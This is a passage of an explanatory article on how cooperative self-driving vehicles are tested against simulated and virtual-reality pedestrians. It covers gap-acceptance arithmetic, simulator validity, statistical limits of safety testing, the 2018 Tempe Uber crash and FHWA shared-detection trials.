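# Testing cooperative autonomous vehicles against virtual pedestrians before field trials: why simulated hazards are used and what they cannot show

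## What is a cooperative autonomous vehicle, and what is a virtual pedestrian?

A cooperative autonomous vehicle is a self-driving vehicle that coordinates its movements with other road users, either by exchanging data or by negotiating who goes first. A virtual pedestrian exists only in a simulation. A computer program may control its movements, or a real person may control them by walking around a laboratory in a virtual-reality headset. Before testing a new vehicle around people on a real street, developers can test it with virtual pedestrians at a simulated crossing, repeating the encounter as often as they like without hurting anyone.

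Such tests can examine whether the vehicle detects the pedestrian and stops in time. They can also examine how well people work out what a driverless car is about to do and whether they leave themselves enough time to cross. Participants who know that the car cannot hit them may cross less carefully than they would on a real road. If so, a vehicle tuned to their behaviour would encounter different behaviour outside the simulation. Comparisons of virtual and real crossings disagree about whether this happens, so it remains a hypothesis.

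### Two meanings of "cooperative"

Engineers mostly call a vehicle "cooperative" when it exchanges messages with other devices. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), a reference document from a vehicle engineering standards body, covers communication that helps an automated vehicle with driving. The other device may be in a second vehicle, in a traffic signal or carried by a pedestrian. Some messages contain only a state, such as a vehicle's position. Others contain an intention, such as its planned path, or seek agreement on a joint plan, as when two vehicles merge. SAE International adds that automated driving does not necessarily need this communication to be safe.

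At a crossing, shared data mainly helps a vehicle learn about people it cannot yet see. Connected Automated Driving's *Status-sharing cooperation*, an entry in a European glossary, gives the example of a roadside unit at a crosswalk that alerts nearby vehicles to an approaching pedestrian. The Federal Highway Administration's *Ensuring Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) and Vulnerable Road Users (VRUs) Safety* (2022), a US literature review, describes how a car could also send the position of a person hidden behind a parked vehicle to the car behind it, before that car's own sensors could detect the person.

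The U.S. Department of Transportation (2025) summarised a simulated test in which a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk once an automated vehicle came within a set distance of the intersection. The researchers ran the encounter with and without shared sensing, for vehicles turning left and going straight. Sharing could prevent 98 percent of the crashes. The equipment was present in the simulation, but on a real street someone must first have bought both the transmitter and the receiver that sharing requires, so the Federal Highway Administration expects the technology to work best once most road users have it. Timing also matters. In *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (Bolovinou, Hadjipavlis and colleagues, 2026), real cars on a test track sent out their positions, and in two cases what their sensors had detected, every 100 milliseconds.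 A car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m between messages.

The other meaning of "cooperative" is that the vehicle works out with people nearby who goes first, which needs no data link. Pedestrians and human drivers often do this with a glance or a wave, but a vehicle with nobody at the wheel has to do it by slowing, stopping or signalling. Researchers have tried signalling with lights, text and symbols on the outside of the vehicle, known as an external display or eHMI (external human-machine interface). *Digital twin in virtual reality for human-vehicle interactions* (Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2023) describes a bar of light across the front of the car. Red meant that the car had found no obstacle and did not plan to brake, and green meant that it was going to stop. Petty and Robb (2023) studied unmarked crossings in the middle of a block, where the right of way is unspecified. Their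 vehicle had a yellow "negotiating" light and, in some trials, a blue "no-yield" light.

Slowing down is also a signal, but an ambiguous one. The Federal Highway Administration reports that researchers asked pedestrians who had been hit by cars why they had stepped out. A common answer was that the car had slowed and they thought it was yielding to them, when it had slowed for something else in the traffic.

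Researchers can use a program in place of the pedestrian to test whether a warning about a hidden person reaches the car in time, but they need a real person to find out whether a yellow light means anything to a stranger at the kerb.

### Kinds of virtual pedestrian

In the simplest arrangement, the street, the car and the person crossing are all simulated. A program controls how this software pedestrian moves, sometimes crudely. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026) compares the rule-based pedestrian that comes with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with a model built to cross as people do. The human-like pedestrian accepted more gaps in traffic when the car would take longer to arrive, as real pedestrians do, and the simulated vehicle braked more smoothly in response. So the choice of pedestrian can change how the vehicle appears to perform,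 even when the driving software is unchanged.

A software pedestrian can also appear to a real vehicle. In *Sim-on-Wheels*, Shen, Chandaka and colleagues (2023) drove a small electric car on a closed track and inserted virtual jaywalkers into its camera images as it moved, and the car physically braked for them. Engineers call this vehicle-in-the-loop testing. In software-in-the-loop testing, the real driving software runs in a simulated world, and in hardware-in-the-loop testing, a physical part, such as the control computer, receives simulated inputs. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) describe these terms in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies. The labels are loose, and they prefer to specify whether each component is real: the road, the other road users, the sensing, the positioning, the steering and brakes, and the computer.

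A virtual pedestrian can also be an avatar, a digital body that copies a real person's movements. Martín Serrano and colleagues fitted each of 18 volunteers with a headset and a motion-capture system and let them walk in a clear area of 3 by 8 metres. The software placed each volunteer's avatar in a virtual copy of an existing crosswalk, where the simulated car's cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) could detect it.

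Even so, those trials tested the people much more than the car, because the researchers had fixed its braking in advance, as is common. In *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the researchers left out emergency braking so that they could trace any collision to the design of the display. A headset study with a scripted car provides little evidence of whether a real automated vehicle would have coped. Testing the person and the vehicle together requires both to be free to react. *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists* (2025) comes close, with a cyclist in place of a pedestrian. A real automated vehicle on one test bench and a real rider on another shared a virtual street and responded to each other in real time.

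### One crossing in numbers

Suppose a car approaches at a steady 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and a person at the kerb wants to cross one lane 3.5 m wide. These are ordinary values. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2024) found speeds of 30 to 50 km/h in 22 of 31 studies, and some researchers took the 3.5 m lane width from British or German road standards.

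The person has a gap of 4 seconds before the car arrives. The car is therefore about 56 m away, and its time to arrival, the seconds until it reaches the crossing point at its present speed, is 4 s. If the person decides to go, they have accepted the gap, and studies of gap acceptance record exactly this decision. At 1.4 m/s the lane takes 2.5 s to cross. That leaves 1.5 s between the person clearing the car's path and the car reaching the same point, which is the safety margin. In general:

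safety margin = time to arrival − delay before starting − (lane width ÷ walking speed)

The delay comes straight off the margin. Someone who hesitates for half a second has 1 s left, and a slower walker can use up the whole of it:

| Walking speed | Delay | Clear of the lane after | Safety margin | Car's distance at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m/s | none | 2.5 s | 1.5 s | 21 m |
| 1.4 m/s | 0.5 s | 3.0 s | 1.0 s | 14 m |
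| 1.0 m/s | none | 3.5 s | 0.5 s | 7 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.5 s | 4.0 s | 0 s | 0 m |

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used post-encroachment time, a measure similar to the safety margin. It is the time between one road user leaving a patch of road and the other entering it. They classed an automated vehicle's behaviour as aggressive when it entered less than 1 s after a pedestrian had left. A half-second hesitation brings the crossing above to the edge of that range.

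All this assumes that the car holds its speed, but a cooperative vehicle might give way. Martín Serrano and colleagues used a gentle braking rate of 0.9 m/s² and a firmer one of 1.8 m/s², both from 30 km/h. The firmer rate would stop the car in the example in about 54 m, just short of the crossing, while the gentle one would need 107 m. Once a car is braking, time to arrival underestimates how long the pedestrian has, because it assumes a constant speed and the car may stop before the crossing. A pedestrian who waits to be sure that the car is braking loses nothing if it stops, but has less time to cross if it doesn't.

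People do not seem to judge gaps by time alone. Tran and colleagues report that participants crossed less often in front of slower vehicles, and suggest that distance is the reason. A 4 s gap is 56 m long at 50 km/h but only 33 m at 30 km/h. A study that reports accepted gaps therefore needs to give the speed too.

One person's decision about one gap reveals little, so researchers offer pedestrians a range of gaps. In the study of interconnected displays, the gaps between vehicles ran from 2.5 to 6.5 s. A pedestrian who crossed the lane described above at 1.4 m/s, with no delay in setting off, would have no margin in the shortest gap and 4 s in the longest. The critical gap, which pedestrians are as likely to accept as to reject, lies somewhere in such a range. A shorter critical gap means that people are willing to cross when they have less time. They are not necessarily careless, because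 someone who sets off promptly and walks fast can take a shorter gap and finish with the same margin.

### The virtual street, and what "valid" means

Participants usually see the street in a headset, which changes the picture as they move their heads. All 31 studies that Tran and colleagues reviewed used one. An older and bulkier alternative is the CAVE, a room where projectors show the street on large screens. Participants walk through the projected street and can still see their own bodies. In 23 of the 31 studies, participants crossed the virtual street. In the other eight, they only indicated a response by speaking or using a hand controller, so researchers could not measure walking speed or safety margin.

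Researchers also ask about presence, the feeling of being in the virtual place. Presence is a person's response, distinct from the technical quality of the equipment, though better equipment may increase it. Feeling present does not establish that people behave as they would in the real place. Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*, used the name "behavioural gap" for the difference between what people do in a virtual situation and in its real equivalent. They measured it by running the same encounter on a real crosswalk and on its virtual copy.

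A simulator has absolute validity if it reproduces the real values, and relative validity if it reproduces only the direction and order of effects. Suppose, with invented figures, that the critical gap, which is the gap people need before they will step out, is 4.5 s on a real street and that an external display reduces it to 4 s. A headset study that finds 3.8 s and 3.3 s measures the effect of the display correctly, but both values are 0.7 s too short. The study could still help a designer choose between displays, but an engineer who relied on its values would programme the vehicle with too short a gap.

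The vehicle's side of the test has a similar problem, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call the reality gap. A simulator that is easier than real conditions gives engineers false confidence, and one that is harder raises false alarms, so they look for faults that the real car does not have. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the International Organization for Standardization published a standard in November 2026 that gives developers and regulators a common way to show that virtual results can be trusted.

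### The usual order of testing

Developers generally begin by testing a simulated car against simulated pedestrians, then let a real vehicle react to simulated people. Next come tests on a closed track, where dummies can stand in for pedestrians, then a field trial among real people with someone ready to take over, and finally open service. Liu and colleagues carried out the early stages at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site. In simulation, the open-source driving program Autoware hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases where the person crossed away from a crosswalk, and in none at a crosswalk. On the track, the team then sent a dummy child on a low robotic platform across the path of a Tesla running the company's own software, which passed all five cases. The stages can overlap or change order. On the same track, the team also fed virtual traffic to a real Lincoln running Autoware.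 S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that the global rules a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026 call for simulation, track testing and real-world trials. UN News (2026) adds that manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles in service.

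## Why not begin with real people on a real street?

Developers start with simulation partly because researchers are not allowed to put volunteers in front of a car to find out whether it will stop. Collisions are also too rare for a trial of ordinary size to measure, and encounters on a real street never repeat exactly. Simulation also lets a team test a vehicle or a display that nobody has built yet.

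### The rule on risk to volunteers

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that vets research on people, must approve most federally funded studies of this kind. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research* (2020) requires that a study's procedures fit sound research design and do not "unnecessarily expose subjects to risk". Any remaining risk must be reasonable given the benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge the study is likely to produce.

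Suppose a team wants to know whether people will step in front of a car whose external display has failed. The team could find out on a real street only by letting some of them do it. Volunteers can make the same mistake in virtual reality without being hit by a car, so an ethics board has good grounds to refuse the street test as unnecessarily dangerous.

This reasoning holds only if the headset study can answer the question. If people cross less carefully when the car is virtual, the study cannot measure how carefully they cross a real road, and the team may have to test outside. It could still keep the risk low by using a slow car, long gaps and a driver ready to brake. The rule therefore allows research on real streets, but not deliberately staging the dangerous encounters that a safety test most needs.

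The rule also covers only people enrolled in a study, but a test vehicle on a public road encounters people who never agreed to take part.

### How many safe crossings are enough?

Let p be the probability of a collision in one crossing, and assume that it is the same each time and that the crossings are independent. The chance that n crossings all end safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the collision probability is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

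(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p this gives p ≈ 3/n

| Crossings without a collision | 95% upper bound on collision probability |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Three hundred crossings without a collision show only that the risk is below 1% per crossing. A vehicle that hit one pedestrian in every thousand would be unfit for any street, yet it would complete 300 crossings without a collision about 74% of the time. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, a team would need about 300,000 collision-free crossings, which would take 625 days at one a minute for eight hours a day. A single collision would raise the requirement to about 470,000 crossings. If the risk really were 1 in 100,000, the vehicles would hit three people on average during 300,000 real crossings.

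A computer can run 300,000 crossings far more quickly, but the bound then applies only to the simulated street. The crossings must also differ, because a deterministic program run on an identical scene 300 times gives the same result each time and no more evidence than a single crossing. Trials with volunteers have a similar problem, since 300 crossings by 18 people are not 300 independent trials.

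Simulation helps more by letting researchers start with the hazard. Suppose, with invented figures, that a child runs out from behind a parked van in 1 of every 10,000 crossings, and that the car hits the child in 1 of every 10 such cases, or 1 of every 100,000 crossings overall. On a street, the team would wait through 10,000 crossings, on average, to see the child once. In simulation, every run can begin with the child behind the van, and 300 varied runs would produce about 30 collisions, which is enough to study. But researchers can't learn from the simulator how often children run out, so someone has to observe real streets to find out.

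### Repeating an encounter, and trying what nobody has built

*A Configurable Simulation Framework for Safety Assessment of Vulnerable Road Users* (2025) gives cost and repeatability as reasons to simulate, since real tests sometimes fail to capture or reproduce a rare hazard. Repeatability matters most when a team is comparing two designs. On a street, a car with a green light and a car without one will arrive at different speeds, in different traffic, in front of different people. In simulation, the team can change only the light and decide at random who sees which version.

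A test track offers some of the same control, because a crash dummy on a moving platform can cross at the same speed every time, but the dummy can't hesitate or turn back. In a headset study, the person can react freely to a car that behaves identically in every trial.

People do not behave exactly the same way in every trial, because they learn. In five of the 31 headset studies that Tran and colleagues reviewed, the car slowed down every time, so participants may have come to expect this and stepped out at once. In 22 others, the car sometimes yielded and sometimes drove on, which gave people a reason to keep watching it.

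Building a working prototype and running it in traffic is slow and expensive, as Tran and colleagues point out, and regulations may require a test driver on board, whose presence can spoil the experiment. USDOT's *In a Simulation, Pedestrians Crossing the Road* (2022), a US Department of Transportation summary of a British virtual-reality study, reports that pedestrians had a smaller safety margin in front of an automated vehicle with no driver present. A team that must keep a driver on board cannot easily look for that effect on a street. This argument for simulation weakens as driverless vehicles enter service and researchers can watch people meet them, but it remains strong for a display that exists only as a drawing.

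### System failures and human-factors failures

An encounter at a crossing can go wrong through a system failure, such as when the vehicle misses the pedestrian, brakes too late or never receives a message about someone out of sight. Even if the equipment works as designed, there can be a human-factors failure, in which a person misreads a signal or trusts the vehicle too much.

Virtual pedestrians can expose many system failures, because the vehicle only needs something to detect and avoid, but they expose only the failures that the simulation allows for. The 2025 framework gives its vehicle idealised awareness of pedestrians by radio, so it cannot show what happens when a message is lost.

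A human-factors failure is harder to simulate because the programmer must already know about it. If the program contains the rule "wait when the light is yellow", every simulated pedestrian will obey it. Real people can interpret the light in ways nobody programmed. The Federal Highway Administration describes a study in which most pedestrians noticed the light from a bar mounted on a vehicle but did not think it was meant for them, and only about a quarter took it for a warning.

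Even a helpful alert system can make pedestrians less attentive. In another experiment that the agency reviewed, pedestrians who were texting received alerts on their phones. The alerts prevented the extra collisions and risky crossings that texting usually causes, but the participants looked at the traffic less than people who were texting without alerts. If an alert fails to arrive, the pedestrian may be watching the traffic less than they would have without the system. A test of the radio link alone would not reveal this risk, nor would a test in which every alert arrived.

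### "Pedestrian in the loop"

In *Pedestrian in the Loop* (2017), Hartmann, Viehweger and colleagues started from the same difficulties and proposed putting a real person into the simulation. They cited a statistical estimate that a highway driving assistant would need 240 million km of testing, which they considered infeasible. For safety reasons, studies of pedestrians in real traffic were mostly observational, so researchers could not assign people to different conditions. In the other kinds of test they compared, the pedestrian mostly followed a fixed, preprogrammed path.

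Hartmann and colleagues' design combined a headset with motion capture, as Martín Serrano and colleagues later did, but the vehicle's own motion-planning software had to respond to the volunteer. Researchers could use this setup to run randomised controlled experiments on dangerous encounters, and could also connect a real vehicle to it. Hartmann and colleagues imagined expanding it into something like an online game, with pedestrians and drivers from different cultures sharing a virtual city.

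The paper is an early statement of the idea and reports no trial of it. The limitations it lists are motion sickness and the amount of computing required. It lists "real pedestrian behaviour" as an advantage, which assumes that people who know the car is virtual will behave like pedestrians on a road. The case for the method depends on this assumption, but the paper does not discuss it.

### The death in Tempe

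On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Fortune (2019) identified her as Elaine Herzberg. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted with its own automated driving system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such crashes, published the fullest account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

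The SUV was travelling at about 71 km/h when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact and about 107 m away. She was crossing from left to right, away from any crosswalk. The system tracked her from then on without recognising her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
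| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, explains why the predictions were so poor. Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it stopped using her past positions and, without that history, treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough to build up some history, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along it. It did not predict that she would enter the SUV's path until the last 1.2 seconds. With 1.5 seconds left, it planned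 to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding her required braking harder than the system's limit of 7 m/s². ATG worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it had programmed the software to suppress braking for one second in such an emergency while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. No alert sounded when this second began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, braking within the limit could no longer prevent the collision, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and began a plan to slow the car gradually.

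The operator in the driving seat was supposed to be the safeguard. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the SUV was moving on public roads. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit Herzberg at 63 km/h, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin a response that prevented the crash.

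ATG's test vehicles had already driven that route about 50,000 times. Its records from September 2016 onwards list 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode, none of which involved a test vehicle hitting a pedestrian. If the 50,000 trips included no pedestrian collisions, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 6 such collisions per 100,000 trips. That bound is a poor guide to the risk when someone crosses, because on many trips nobody would have crossed in front of the car.

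A simulated pedestrian could have exposed the flaw in the software much sooner. After the crash, ATG recreated the encounter in simulation with a version of the software from September 2018. That version classified the pedestrian correctly at about 88 m, started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. ATG could have simulated someone crossing away from a crosswalk before March 2018, because it knew that people did this and trained its operators to expect it.

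The realism of the simulated sensors would have mattered, however. The old software was not built to expect a pedestrian to cross there, but it could predict a crossing from the person's movement as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. In the crash, changes in classification erased Herzberg's movement history. A simulator that supplied the correct label throughout would have prevented those changes, so the old software might have passed the test.

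Volvo also simulated the crash, to see what the SUV's original emergency braking would have done. ATG had disabled that equipment during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and angle. The SUV avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the simulation might overstate how well the braking would have worked, but a track test had similar results. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, sent a dummy pushing a bicycle across the path of the same model, which either stopped in time or slowed significantly. If ATG had run such a comparison beforehand, it could have learned that its own system was worse in this situation than the Volvo braking it had disabled.

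Neither exercise would have revealed what the operator would do. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, with ATG's poor risk assessment and oversight contributing. People are bad at watching automation for faults, and they get worse as faults become rarer. ATG's training included dummies on a closed course, but trainees there knew to expect a hazard. To find this failure in a simulator, the company would have needed to test operators through long, uneventful drives. It would have been simpler to check the recordings from the camera that already filmed the operator in each vehicle, but supervisors rarely did.

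Herzberg would have been hard to represent with volunteers. Toxicology tests found methamphetamine at a level that the NTSB considered a strong sign of impairment, and laboratories do not recruit people in that condition for virtual road-crossing studies. A warning from a roadside sensor might not have saved her either. The road would have needed a sensor at that spot. ATG's software also went wrong in determining whether she was a hazard, and a vehicle that receives a warning must still determine this itself, according to the Federal Highway Administration fact sheet *Perception Sharing for Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA)* (2025).

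### False assurance

A safe test can still put people in danger if they trust its result too readily. USDOT's *A Simulation Study on Cooperative Perception for Vulnerable Road Users (VRU)* (2025), the source summary for the 98 percent figure for shared sensing, includes the words "under ideal conditions" in its headline but not in the finding lower down, so anyone who copies only the finding will lose that qualification. The Federal Highway Administration was more guarded in its own review, saying that the real extent of the benefits would not be clear without more real-world testing.

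Defenders of simulation reply that it is meant to filter out bad designs, not to clear good ones for the street. As Hartmann and colleagues explain, engineers can declare a system unsafe if a simulated run reaches an unsafe state, but they cannot directly declare it safe if no run does, because they may have missed one that would have. Rejecting a display that half the participants misread therefore takes much less evidence than approving one that they all understood.

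The reply is sound but incomplete, because a simulated test catches only the hazards that somebody put into it. Its value also depends on what the company does after a vehicle passes. When ATG returned to public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each vehicle and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

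## How does a vehicle meet a pedestrian who is not there?

An automated vehicle responds to a pedestrian in stages. Perception software turns raw data from the vehicle's cameras, radar and lidar into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed. Planning software predicts where the objects will go and chooses a path for the vehicle, and control software then works the steering and brakes. A pedestrian reported by radio is usually added directly to the object list, because the sender has already done the detecting.

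Engineers can insert a virtual pedestrian at any of these stages, but the test then skips every stage before that point. The main set-ups differ in what they leave out:

| Set-up | Real | Simulated | Failures it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software in a simulated street | Driving software | Street, vehicle, sensors, radio, pedestrian | Faults in real sensors, radios and brakes; human behaviour that nobody programmed |
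| Real vehicle on a track, with road users sent by radio | Vehicle, brakes, road surface, radio | Other road users | Faults in cameras and lidar |
| Virtual pedestrian added to the sensor data | Perception software, often the whole vehicle | The pedestrian's appearance and movement | Sensor problems that the rendering leaves out |
| Participant in a headset or CAVE | The person | Street, usually the vehicle and its sensors | Faults in a real vehicle; any change in behaviour that real danger would cause |
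| Pedestrian simulator linked to a driving simulator | Pedestrian and driver | Street, vehicle, sensors | The same, and faults in automated driving if a person drives |
| Dummy on a programmable platform | Vehicle, sensors, brakes, road | The pedestrian's body and movement | Misunderstanding, hesitation and other human reactions |

### Driving software in a simulated street

The cheapest set-up runs a loop many times a second. The simulator moves the pedestrian and the traffic, calculates the readings the vehicle's sensors would produce and passes them to the driving software. The software returns steering and braking commands, and the simulator moves the car accordingly. A separate program controls when the pedestrian steps out.

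The simulator can supply sensor data at two levels of detail. At sensor level, it generates camera images or laser points, and the perception software has to find the pedestrian in them. At object level, it bypasses the perception software and supplies a list of objects, perhaps with small errors added. Object-level simulation is simpler, but it would have hidden the classification fault in the Tempe crash.

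### The US highway agency's shared-detection tests

The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) tests that produced the 98 percent figure for shared sensing worked at object level. FHWA's *Enhancing Vulnerable Road User Safety at Signalized Intersections* (2024) describes them in full. A simulated car approached an intersection on a green light, with three stationary trucks blocking its view of the crosswalk. When the car came within a set distance, a pedestrian began crossing its path. The car could not detect the pedestrian until it had passed the last truck, but a lidar at the intersection had a clear view.

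In half of the runs, the roadside equipment sent the pedestrian's position to the car about ten times a second. It used the sensor data sharing message, a standard format for reporting objects that the sender has detected, so the pedestrian did not need to carry a transmitter. The car's software combined these reports with its own detections, projected the pedestrian's path 10 seconds ahead in a straight line, and yielded if that path met the car's.

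The car either turned left at 14 or 18 km/h or went straight on at 32 or 48 km/h. The team also used two walking speeds for each manoeuvre and two settings for how far from the pedestrian the car should stop, which made eight combinations per manoeuvre. They ran each combination three times with shared detection and three times without, for a total of 96 runs.

All 48 runs without shared detection ended in a crash. With shared detection, all 24 left turns were safe, but the 24 straight runs, which were faster, included one crash and five near misses. FHWA defined a near miss as a time to collision below 1.5 seconds.

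The crash rate without shared detection was high because the team chose starting conditions that it expected to produce a crash or near miss at least 75% of the time. The 98% is therefore a share of staged crashes and doesn't show how many crashes the technology would prevent on ordinary streets. The figure is also rough. One crash in the 48 runs with shared detection would be compatible with a true crash rate of nearly 10% even if the runs had been independent, and they were 16 situations repeated three times.

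FHWA also discarded eight runs in which the software or the simulation malfunctioned. In four of them, the car lost part of its map of the road ahead, and either drove off the road or failed to move again after yielding. FHWA excluded these because the fault was unrelated to shared detection, but the same fault contributed to the one crash that counted:

| Seconds before the crash | Event |
|---|---|
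| 3.6 | The pedestrian set off with the car 40 m away, and took 0.7 s to reach walking speed. |
| 2.9 | For 0.6 s, the software checked for a collision using the speed it had commanded, which the car had not yet reached. It found none. |
| 2.3 | The software lost part of the road ahead and could not plan a path for 0.4 s. |
| 1.9 | It detected the danger and commanded a stop for 0.4 s, too briefly to slow the car much. |
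| 1.5 | A message arrived without the pedestrian in it. The software dropped the pedestrian and took 0.3 s to accept them again. |
| 1.2 | The car was 10 m away at 35 km/h. It braked hard but was still moving at 14 km/h when it hit the pedestrian. |

The simulated radio link was perfect, so the software lost the pedestrian before the message was sent. Simulation is good at finding this sort of fault because engineers can trace each tenth of a second afterwards. The tests also exposed faults in the car's own tracking software, which introduced errors of up to about 2 m in most runs, although the roadside reports were always within 0.14 m of the pedestrian's true position. FHWA says pedestrian detection needs a precision of 0.5 to 1.5 m. In a typical run, the car also had no track of the moving pedestrian 20 to 50% of the time.

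The tests could not establish whether a real roadside lidar would detect a pedestrian in rain, or whether the message would get through. FHWA has since put the system into a real vehicle. According to *Perception Sharing for Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Using Sensor-Data-Sharing Messages*, a 2026 FHWA fact sheet, more than 500 people rode in it at a transport congress in Atlanta in 2025. A roadside camera detected a pedestrian crossing in front of an emergency vehicle, and the car behind received the message and yielded. The camera, radio and brakes were real, but such a demonstration does not measure how often they fail. FHWA lists tests with varying delay, packet loss and sensor error as future work.

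### Delay, lost messages and position error

Engineers can vary message delay, packet loss and position error in software. They add delay by holding each message back before the vehicle receives it, and they imitate packet loss by discarding some messages. For position error, they shift the reported position by a random amount, as FHWA did with errors of up to 0.1 m in each direction. FHWA's simulator also included a program for modelling radio networks, but the team assumed a perfect link.

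The effect of delay is easy to calculate. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, a car travels 13.9 × 0.1 = 1.4 m during a delay of 100 ms. Suppose that without the delay it would have stopped just short of the pedestrian, braking at 8 m/s², the limit in FHWA's tests. It now starts braking 1.4 m too late, and the speed at which it reaches the pedestrian is:

impact speed = √(2 × braking rate × distance lost) = √(2 × 8 × 1.39) = 4.7 m/s, or 17 km/h

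| Delay | Distance lost at 30 km/h | Impact speed | Distance lost at 50 km/h | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.8 m | 13 km/h | 1.4 m | 17 km/h |
| 200 ms | 1.7 m | 19 km/h | 2.8 m | 24 km/h |
| 500 ms | 4.2 m | 29 km/h | 6.9 m | 38 km/h |

These figures are for the borderline case. A car that receives the warning with 20 m to spare can stop despite half a second of delay.

The radio may account for little of the delay. In an earlier test, FHWA reported that its system took less than 6.5 ms to transfer and process a pedestrian's position, and in 6.5 ms a car at 50 km/h moves 9 cm. The message schedule can add more delay, because at ten messages a second, a pedestrian who steps out just after one message does not appear until the next, up to 100 ms later. If each message includes the time of measurement, the receiver can estimate how far the pedestrian has walked since then,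 but it cannot undo the distance the car has travelled.

Each lost message adds another 100 ms of delay. If the link loses 10% of messages at random, the chance of losing any particular three in a row is 1 in 1,000. Losses on a real street may come in bursts, for instance while a truck blocks the signal, which would make a test that drops messages only at random too easy. The result also depends on the receiving software. In the FHWA crash, the pedestrian was missing from a message, and the software then took 0.3 s to accept the pedestrian again, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 4.2 m.

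A random position error that changes with every message will partly average out as the software tracks the pedestrian, but a constant one, such as a badly aligned roadside camera might cause, will not. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a 2 m error can make someone waiting at the kerb appear to be in the middle of the car's path, or the reverse.

To choose realistic values for all three, engineers need measurements on real equipment.

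### A real car among road users sent by radio

Tests on a track can use a real radio link. At Mcity, a real car drives on the empty track while a computer simulates other road users around it. The car and the simulation exchange positions by radio and stay synchronised, so the car and the simulated traffic can respond to each other.

Mahbub, Karri and colleagues (2020), in *A Decentralized Time- and Energy-Optimal Control Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles*, used this design to test a speed controller in an Audi A3 plug-in hybrid. They first simulated the whole route. Then they had the car follow the simulated speeds on rollers, and checked on a bench that the controller could exchange messages with virtual traffic. They drove at Mcity only after these tests. There, the car merged from a ramp, passed through a reduced-speed zone and went round a roundabout in virtual congestion.

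Mahbub and colleagues used only vehicles as virtual road users, but a pedestrian could be added in the same way, as an object in a sensor data sharing message. The car would have to plan and brake on a real road surface, with its real weight and tyres, but with nobody in front of it. The test would also include real transmission delays and losses, an area where they consider pure simulation weak. Their controller assumes that messages arrive instantly and without error. They suggest relaxing this assumption by working out the largest likely error and widening the safety distances to match.

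The cameras and lidar have no part in such a test, because there is nothing on the track for them to detect. This kind of test suits a pedestrian hidden behind a truck, whom the car could know about only by radio, much better than one in plain view. If a message fails to arrive, the car cannot detect the virtual pedestrian at all, whereas it would probably still see a real person with its own sensors. The test may therefore exaggerate the effect of lost messages while leaving the perception system untested.

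### Putting the pedestrian in front of the sensors

To include perception in the test, engineers have to give the sensors, or the software that processes their data, something to detect. Shen and colleagues did this by drawing jaywalkers into the camera images of a moving car. The perception software had to find the jaywalkers, but the camera's lens and image chip received no light from them.

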